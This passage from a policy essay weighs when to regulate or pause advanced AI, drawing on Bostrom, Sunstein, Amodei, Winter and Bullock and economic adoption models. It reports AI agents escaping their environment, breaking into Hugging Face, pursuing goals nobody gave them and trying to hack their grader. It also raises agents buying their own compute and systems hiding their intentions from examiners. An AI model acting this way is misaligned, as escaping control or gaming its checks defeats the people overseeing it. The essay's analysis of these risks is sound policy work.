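If the medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33.3%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at a rate *r*. Expected years of life, if launch comes at time *t*, are

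$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\big(1-p_0e^{-rt}\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the number of years lived before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time, which is when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or immediately if it is already lower. The delays below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from this rule.

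| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

When safety research is slow, it is best to accept an enormous risk, because people die faster than the risk falls. The best time to launch also depends on values. With a 50% starting risk that falls 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again.

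In a fuller version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. It is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before releasing it widely. With a 20% starting risk, the best pause in his eight scenarios ranges from none to 1.3 years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch or wait depending on the results instead of fixing a date in advance, which is a form of Rinehart's option.

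A pause can also become permanent. Bostrom describes a moratorium that governments present as brief but that "calcifies into a de facto permaban." Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant developer or a global body with broad discretion.

Critics object chiefly to what the model leaves out. It counts only people now alive, so it gives no weight to the loss of all later generations. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, objected that even people now alive want more than years of good life, and that one thing they want is for the world not to end. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he would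 not defend the paper's moral stance as correct, or endorse it all things considered, but thought its implications worth working out. The paper disclaims support for any particular policy. It also does not favour having no controls, since a well-timed pause requires somebody with the power to stop and enough information to know when.

### The tools already in hand

Waiting can also remove options, as it can with emissions. In the invented example, suppose that harm from the first period continues into the second and causes a loss of *L* even if the legislature then passes the rule. Waiting is then worth 15 − *L*/2, and passing a permanent rule now is better if *L* exceeds 10.

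Rinehart replies that governments can act without a new statute. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. The Justice Department had already acted against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission had settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair use of an algorithm. Massachusetts announced that its existing laws covered AI. Rinehart wants legislators to address actual harms and fill gaps in these laws, and he endorses Thierer's preference for narrow measures, such as a Virginia proposal on AI fraud. He thinks rules for speculative dangers should come from the federal government.

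This answer works well for discrimination and fraud, where a court can identify the company responsible and order it to stop. It works less well for harms that continue after the company stops. For example, a recall does little once strangers have copied a file. On existential risk, Rinehart holds that "detection is more important than prevention." But someone has to detect the danger early enough for a response to work, and Winter and Bullock object in *Radical Optionality* that governments may need more time to build that ability than waiting would leave them.

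### Which premises evidence can test

How heavily to discount the future, and whether to count people not yet born, are moral questions. Most of the other premises are factual.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rules persist | Rules that firms and officials defend after their purpose has gone | Legislatures that amend or repeal rules soon after learning they were wrong |
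| Waiting teaches regulators | Harms that become visible while officials can still limit them | Systems that spread widely before anyone understands their effects |
| A lost lead stays lost | Followers that fall further behind after a pause | Followers that catch up by copying or spending more |
| Existing law is enough | Cases that stop AI harms before they spread | Harms with no legal remedy, or only a late one |
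| Faster AI saves lives soon | Treatments that reach patients earlier because of AI | Clinical trials and delivery that take as long as before |

Bostrom himself expects little quick medical benefit from systems short of full general intelligence, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. The argument for moving fast to save lives therefore depends mainly on what more advanced systems could do. Objections to a rule for today's chatbots or hiring software have to rest more on how hard the rule would be to repeal. Even a rule that is easy to repeal may be a mistake if a rival gains a permanent lead while it is in force.

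## The case for restraining AI before it spreads

People who want to restrain AI now can accept that rules are sometimes hard to repeal. They argue that even those rules are easier to undo than the worst harms AI could cause. Legislation cannot bring back the victims of a catastrophe, delete every copy of a model that people have downloaded, or regain control of a system that has escaped.

Escape is the least familiar of these. Dean Ball, whose criticism of the Texas bill Rinehart quoted, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He has written about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Shutting down the developer's servers would not stop such an agent. In a much milder incident in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of the environment where the company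 was running them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A principle for catastrophes

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should give something up to keep a choice open. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein paired this principle with a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes, even very unlikely ones.

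Under the mildest version of the principle, regulators would weigh a catastrophe by its expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but people tend to treat a chance that small as zero. Politicians also put off precautions that cost voters money now and help people decades later. Under a stronger version, regulators would spend more than the expected harm justifies, as a kind of insurance premium, because a catastrophe would also destroy much of what survivors need to recover.

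The most demanding version of the argument for restraint applies when regulators can describe the worst outcome but can't estimate its probability. Sunstein thinks it can then make sense to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that regulators still have to weigh a precaution's downsides, including any catastrophe it makes more likely.

Applied to AI, the argument runs:

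1. AI systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can put reliable odds on it.
2. The catastrophe would be permanent, and so would some of the steps leading to it, such as the escape of a system or the release of a dangerous model.
3. Precautions work only if governments take them before those steps.
4. If restraint turns out to be unnecessary, governments can lift it, and people will get most of AI's benefits later.
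5. Regulators who can't put odds on a permanent catastrophe should pay to prevent it, as long as the precaution costs far less and doesn't bring about a catastrophe of its own.

Therefore governments should restrain AI before dangerous systems spread, without waiting for proof of harm.

The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, but only if restraint would work. As with the climate programme that fails, maximin gives a country no reason to restrain its own developers if a foreign developer might cause the catastrophe anyway. Most supporters therefore want several countries to act together.

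### Lost money and lost lives

Sunstein counts money sunk in pollution control as an irreversible loss, alongside damage to the climate. Environmentalists object that a country can earn back the money it wasted on scrubbers, but nothing can replace a dead person or an extinct species. If the two kinds of loss can't be compared, a regulator facing an irreversible threat to life doesn't need to ask what a precaution costs.

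Sunstein answers that restraint can also lead to deaths. Expensive rules raise prices and put some people out of work, and poorer people tend to die younger. Restraining AI may lead to deaths more directly, because the benefits it delays include medicines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) while arguing for a slowdown. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

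The answer refutes the claim that only one side of the decision involves lives, but it doesn't show that the losses are equal. Delay deprives some people now alive of the years that better medicine would have given them, while the worst catastrophe would kill everyone, including those people, and prevent all later generations. The environmentalists' only remaining objection is this difference in scale, and anyone who relies on it has to address how likely the catastrophe is.

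### Those who want the means to pause

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

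Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. All the companies are safer if they all slow down, but each does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do, so good intentions inside one company can't solve the problem.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* both point out that the signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

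This is a request for an option in the economists' sense, which the government would create through research and diplomacy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that published recommendations in response to the letter, lists two of them as ways to create "option value" for international cooperation. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking that each side complies. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the same problems. These measures would cost much less than a pause, so most objections to a pause don't apply to them. A critic could still worry that governments with these tools would use them too readily.

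### Those who want to slow down

Amodei goes further than the letter and wants companies to improve their models more slowly. He says two things changed his mind. The first is that progress, he writes, has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

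According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has similarly written that no lab has solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the redwood example, he is claiming that waiting now produces information, which it would not have done three years earlier. He is also claiming that researchers can learn what they need without building stronger models.

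His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to verify that they keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States.

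In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that these include government power to block unsafe models and a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

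Amodei's company would have to follow the rules he proposes, and it may find that easier than smaller rivals would. That is a reason to examine how the rules are designed, but his profiting from AI doesn't make the risk he describes any smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants more restraint, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without that assumption, it is hard to see why a wait of 60 to 90 days would be enough.

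### Those who want a halt

Others want governments to forbid superintelligence outright. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Advocates of a treaty to this effect accept that it could last for decades and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think a race would be worse. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, sets out another route to delay. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

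| Proposal | What it would restrain at once | When the restraint would end |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing | Governments would decide later whether to use the tools |
| Amodei's principles | The rate at which companies improve their models | After each wait or safety check, with no end date for the system as a whole |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
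| Casar and Sanders's bill | Development of superintelligence | Never, unless Congress repeals the ban |

The argument that restraint is reversible fits some of these proposals better than others. Casar and Sanders want their ban to last, for the reason Sunstein gives in discussing precommitment value, so they can't also defend it as a temporary measure that a later Congress will lift.

### The pause that never ends

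In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the participants couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible or whether it would help.

The most serious objection to come out of that period, which Bostrom also raises, is that a temporary pause could become indefinite without anyone planning it. Governments might require developers to prove that a system is safe before they resume. But a capable system could hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers might be unable to supply the proof for decades. Meanwhile chips would get cheaper and researchers would find better methods. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump in capabilities would be when it ended, and the more reason officials would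 have to extend it. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were would also support an extension. Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power, meant to last three months, became part of a plan to abandon it altogether.

A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose an international ban on chips made computing ten times as expensive. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and at that rate the increase would disappear in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. To keep the pause in place, governments would have to watch more people and more research each year, and force reluctant countries to take part. Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a global government able to do this would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe.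 If she is right, restraint fails the last condition of the argument above, because the precaution itself risks catastrophe.

Supporters of a pause have several replies. The first is that the two halves of the objection conflict. If a pause can't survive without a world police state, and most governments would rather abandon the pause than accept one, then the pause will probably collapse. That would disappoint its supporters, but it wouldn't be permanent.

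Advocates of a pause also say that it need not stop everything. Governments could let safety research continue and approve particular kinds of systems as evidence comes in, much as countries that gave up open-air nuclear tests continued laboratory work. Officials would then make a series of smaller decisions instead of one decision to resume everything. This works only if developers can produce the evidence required for approval, since a demand for strict proof would bring back the original problem.

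Finally, supporters argue that a government may need a way to stop AI at short notice and can't build one during an emergency. Someone who rejects an indefinite pause can still agree with this, and the letter's signatories asked for little more.

How much weight to give the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on how dangerous AI is without one. In another invented example, today's world is worth 100, a world with safe advanced AI is worth 200, and a world after a catastrophe is worth 0. The example leaves out any harm from the delay itself.

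| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | Risk after a pause | Value of going ahead | Value if the pause ends | Highest acceptable chance that it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 180 | 190 | 11% |
| 30% | 10% | 140 | 180 | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 100 | 150 | 100% |

In the first row, even a modest chance that a pause becomes permanent makes pausing a mistake, while in the last row a permanent pause is no worse than going ahead. If a permanent pause also brings tyranny, and such a world is worth only 20, the limits on that chance in the three rows fall to 6%, 25% and 38%.

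The Hugging Face attack weakens an argument that critics of a long pause could make in 2023. They could say that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it. In the attack, the agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and used methods nobody had allowed. This is a reason to move down the table, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, or how far down to move.

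There is less evidence about how long an AI pause would last. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. That restriction covered one company, whereas a treaty would bind many governments, any of which might refuse to relax it. But a treaty would also depend on the continued consent of the strongest governments. If the United States or China withdrew, the others would have little reason to stay.

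## The case for building government capacity first

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI down to be built before anyone decides whether to use them. Three months earlier, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had proposed the same order for regulation in general. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They call the plan radical because they think governments should spend almost any amount of money, effort and political capital on it.

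### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock ask readers to grant four things:

1. Someone may well develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. Governments will have to oversee a technology this powerful if it has military as well as civilian uses.
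4. Building the institutions to do that takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The case for building capacity first depends mainly on the claim that institutions take years to build. If a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month, it could follow Rinehart's advice, keep its authority in reserve and lose very little. But the same claim weakens the case if the danger is close. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a programme that takes years will finish too late, and governments will have to act with the staff and laws they already have.

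### Against the market and against strict precaution

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who want to leave AI to the market. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. But nobody seriously proposes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have military uses on that scale, some regulation is certain, and a government that hasn't prepared is likely to regulate harshly or incompetently.

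Winter and Bullock suspect that people who reject all regulation tacitly doubt that AI will become very powerful. Dean Ball doesn't fit this description neatly. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and that the use of AI in bioweapons research is a real threat. He still worries that adopting the wrong rules too early could freeze society into a brittle order. This is more an objection to early rules, which Winter and Bullock also oppose, than to preparation.

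Winter and Bullock object to strict precaution because every revolutionary technology is risky, so a rule that bans whatever its maker can't prove safe would ban transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They take the argument from catastrophe more seriously, but they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the risk while authoritarian states carried on. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it might also lead to catastrophe. This is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss that outweighs everything else, but it doesn't show that the two risks are equally likely. To choose between them, Winter and Bullock rely on what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. But nobody could have observed a technology that killed everyone, so past experience is a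 poor guide to that risk.

Officials might also try to predict what AI will do and write detailed rules in advance, but Winter and Bullock think governments are terrible at this. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping shortly before the personal computer made most of the act obsolete.

### What governments would build

Information comes first. Transparency duties make companies publish their safety policies, so that outside researchers can criticise them. Reporting duties make companies send more sensitive details to an agency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require publication, while the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks for much fuller documents, some of which go to a regulator. Winter and Bullock think reporting in the United States belongs at the federal level, because states generally can't handle such material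 securely. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule. By their reckoning, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. (Gathering the test results would take more work than sending them, though companies at the frontier already run such tests.)

Auditors would then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more of a burden than reports.

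Employees are another source of information. California protects workers who report violations of the law, and SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. Some dangerous actions are legal, though. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software security flaws, and releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who tell the government about serious and specific dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

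Companies may hesitate to share safety information for fear of antitrust law, so Winter and Bullock want the government to clarify what the law allows. They also want agencies and allied governments to set up secure channels before an emergency, and governments to test models themselves and pay for independent testers. In the United States, this testing requires a larger budget for CAISI, the federal testing centre, whose British counterpart receives about ten times as much. Winter and Bullock also recommend security standards that protect model weights from theft, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts.

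Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They want governments to employ more experts than today's rules require, and to keep a reserve corps of private specialists they can call on in a crisis. A law is of little use without such people. The podcast conversation *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) covers the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, likewise advised that if Britain begins with a narrow AI bill, the bill should aim to build regulatory capacity and improve the science of public-safety risks.

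### Triggers and thresholds

Winter and Bullock also want rules that stay dormant until a stated event occurs. Suppose a legislature passes a law today that takes effect once a model passes a particular test of its ability to help design a pathogen. The developer must then hold back the model until an agency approves the safeguards. The law costs companies almost nothing before that point, and the legislature doesn't need to vote again when the test result arrives. But the law works only if the test measures the right thing and somebody competent runs it before release, so reporting and testing would have to come first.

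The definition of a "frontier model" shows how hard it is to write such conditions. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best then available. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. To lower the threshold, California would have had to pass another bill, which would have taken many months if it succeeded at all. An agency with power over the definition could have changed it much sooner.

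The example proves a little less than Winter and Bullock claim. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments and the later training that turned the base model into R1. The threshold would still have covered more expensive models, so it would have been incomplete rather than, as they put it, more or less obsolete. The fixed figure probably also had a purpose. The definition in an earlier draft was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost threshold to assure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A flexible definition gives up that assurance, which Sunstein would call precommitment value.

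### Treating a rule as an investment

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) apply the idea of an option to regulation itself, treating it as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and some of the possible harm is close to existential.

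One alternative they consider is breakeven analysis, which calculates how effective a rule must be to justify its cost. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and the harm it guards against would cost $500 billion, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by 0.2 percentage points. An official who can't estimate the chance itself may still be able to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

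Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, monitor what happens and reopen decisions as evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock start from much the same uncertainty but advise waiting to regulate. Much of the difference depends on how easily a government can reverse a rule. As with Rinehart's argument, the easier a mistaken rule is to repeal, the weaker the case for waiting. Gibson and Tang's advice suits rules that are easy to revise, perhaps because they contain a sunset clause, while Winter and Bullock believe that regulation is usually harder to undo than people expect.

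### Is preparation really an option?

*Real options theory in strategic management* defines an option more strictly than Rinehart does, requiring that both the later action and its cost be specified. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, complained that people were applying the term to any series of small investments, although such a series is flexible only if the investor can and will stop. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how firms adopt AI, reduces their argument to three conditions: a credible right, a limited loss and a real decision to make later.

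A government that has prepared may still lack the authority to act. Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws partly because Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would be unlikely to reverse it. But Congress would also have to pass any rule that a well-informed agency recommended. Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would give officials knowledge but no power to order anything. They accept that the classic catastrophe scenarios call for quick executive action, but they deliberately left out wider emergency powers because a government might abuse them, for example to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. Trigger-based rules do give the government credible authority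 to act, because the legislature votes on them before the emergency.

Preparations can also lapse. The Biden-era reporting rule never took effect, because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

It is also doubtful that losses are limited. Winter and Bullock say that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of helping would justify its cost a thousand times over. Money does matter little if the stakes are that high. But a 5% chance of doing harm counts just as much, and the size of the budget doesn't limit that harm. Winter and Bullock recognise this when they tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures.

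The third condition is a real decision about when to act. A financial option has a visible market price and an expiry date. Adner and Levinthal point out that a firm's research project usually has neither, and that one failed test never proves the project would fail with more time. Managers at one company used "death row" for projects they had agreed to end but kept reprieving. Regulators have similar trouble starting, because they can seldom prove that the moment to act has come, and another year of study always seems reasonable. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when regulation has become necessary.

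Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the criteria and deadlines at the start, which fits trigger-based rules but conflicts with flexible definitions. A legislature could compromise by writing the danger and the duty it triggers into law and letting an agency update the test for that danger. Companies and politicians would then press the agency to make the test easier or harder to pass.

The summer of 2026 gave some idea of how ready governments were. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. On 24 August the institute and a Washington think tank held an event on how policymakers might respond. A rule triggered by an escape could have settled part of the response beforehand. The institute's own failures also suggest that expertise alone doesn't prevent accidents.

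### The chance of acting in time

The value of waiting depends on whether the government is ready to act. For the invented rule, with even odds of gaining 30 or losing 20 a period, waiting was worth 15 and passing the rule at once was worth 10. That assumed the legislature was sure to act once it learned the rule's true effect. If an unprepared government acts in time only 40% of the time, waiting is worth 6, less than passing the rule at once.

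Suppose preparation reduces the payoff by 2. Let *q* be the chance that the prepared government acts in time when the harm is real, and *m* the chance that it imposes the rule needlessly when the harm is not real. Preparing is then worth 15*q* − 10*m* − 2.

| Chance of acting in time (*q*) | Value if it never regulates needlessly | Value if it regulates needlessly 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.5 | 9.5 |
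| 70% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Preparing is the best of the three plans only when the government nearly always acts in time and without mistakes. If it does so 70% of the time, preparing is still better than waiting unprepared, but passing the rule now is better than either. At 50%, preparing is worse than waiting unprepared. Tewari found a similar condition for firms, for which a pilot project is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the project costs. The example favors unprepared governments by assuming that they never regulate needlessly, whereas Winter and Bullock expect them to make more mistakes than prepared ones.

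### A hammer, or an excuse

Libertarians object that a government able to regulate will find reasons to do so. Adner and Levinthal offer some support, observing that executives who hold an option can give it up more easily than managers whose careers depend on it. Similarly, a legislature that funds a testing agency holds the option, but the agency's staff have a professional interest in finding dangers that call for rules.

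Winter and Bullock accept that officials might abuse new powers, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise those officials. They argue that reports, tests and hiring are hard to use against anyone, and they suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. Bullock adds that companies may prefer a competent government if the public suddenly demands regulation. Winter and Bullock reply to critics who would leave the work to private regulators that the leading proposals, including Ball's, still need a competent public office to license those regulators.

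Giving an agency only mild powers limits the harm it can cause by mistake, but it also limits what it can do in an emergency.

People who want immediate restraint have the opposite worry, that preparation will replace action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that research into AI's risks is useful, but warns that vague calls to improve understanding first could become token gestures that delay regulation. Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back capacity-building while they campaign for more. They also say that preparation may stop being enough.

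That answer works if support for a stronger bill survives the passage of a modest one. Legislators might instead treat the modest bill as proof that they have dealt with AI, and its opponents could then claim the same. A trigger makes this harder if legislators choose a criterion that a dangerous model would actually meet.

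## Whether waiting or deploying teaches more

Rinehart, Amodei, and Winter and Bullock want to delay different things, but each of their plans is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. Economists have modelled two ways society could learn about AI's harms. If knowledge builds up over time, as researchers study the systems and look for misuse, society usually does best to adopt AI slowly. If it comes only from people using the systems, adopting them quickly is often better.

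### Learning from quiet years

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy of many sectors that all use an old technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology is damaged, and some can't switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a model that writes better also writes better disinformation.

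Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance λ of striking each year, so every quiet year is some evidence that none will. Starting from an estimated probability μ₀, the estimate after *t* quiet years is

$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}+1-\mu_0}$$

In the version Acemoglu and Lensman use for their numbers, a sector should switch when

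$$Q_N-Q_O\;>\;\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the sector's gain this year, the new technology's output (*Q_N*) minus the old technology's (*Q_O*). The right side is what the sector risks. A disaster strikes this year with probability μλ, and if it does, the sector has a probability η of getting stuck. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output and also suffers damage of δ times the new technology's output, where δ is greater than 1. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* converts a growing yearly loss into its total value today.

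Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in δ, the damage a disaster would cause. No sector should switch at the start, when the new technology is barely better than the old one and μ, the probability of a disaster, still seems fairly high. As the quality gap widens and μ falls, sectors should switch in order from least to most dangerous. If they all switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back. Adoption also speeds up over time, because halving μ roughly doubles the highest δ at which a sector should switch.

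For their example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows 2% a year. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6% a year (43, by the rule above) and almost 60 if it grows 3.8%. The rule gives these figures for the years in between:

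| Quiet years | Estimated chance of disaster | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A better technology can spread more slowly, partly because its damage grows with it, so losses mount faster in a sector that is stuck with it. A loss of 1 a year that grows with the technology is worth about 71 today at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Faster growth also moves most of the technology's benefits into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them. Early on, faster growth can still speed up adoption because the quality gap widens sooner, as in year 20.

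This result holds only when a disaster would do large damage. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate. As the two rates converge, the best level of adoption falls to zero, so small changes in either one have a large effect.

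Unregulated firms would move faster, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company may even profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing the order in which they adopt the technology, so the most dangerous might still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous sectors choose freely whether to adopt it and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that usually means a supervised trial.

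### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. With 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years, and over that time the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9%. They call the equal learning speed a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely.

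Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful and a share *x* of the economy uses it in the first period, the planner finds out with probability *x*, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses AI and is certain to learn the truth if everybody does.

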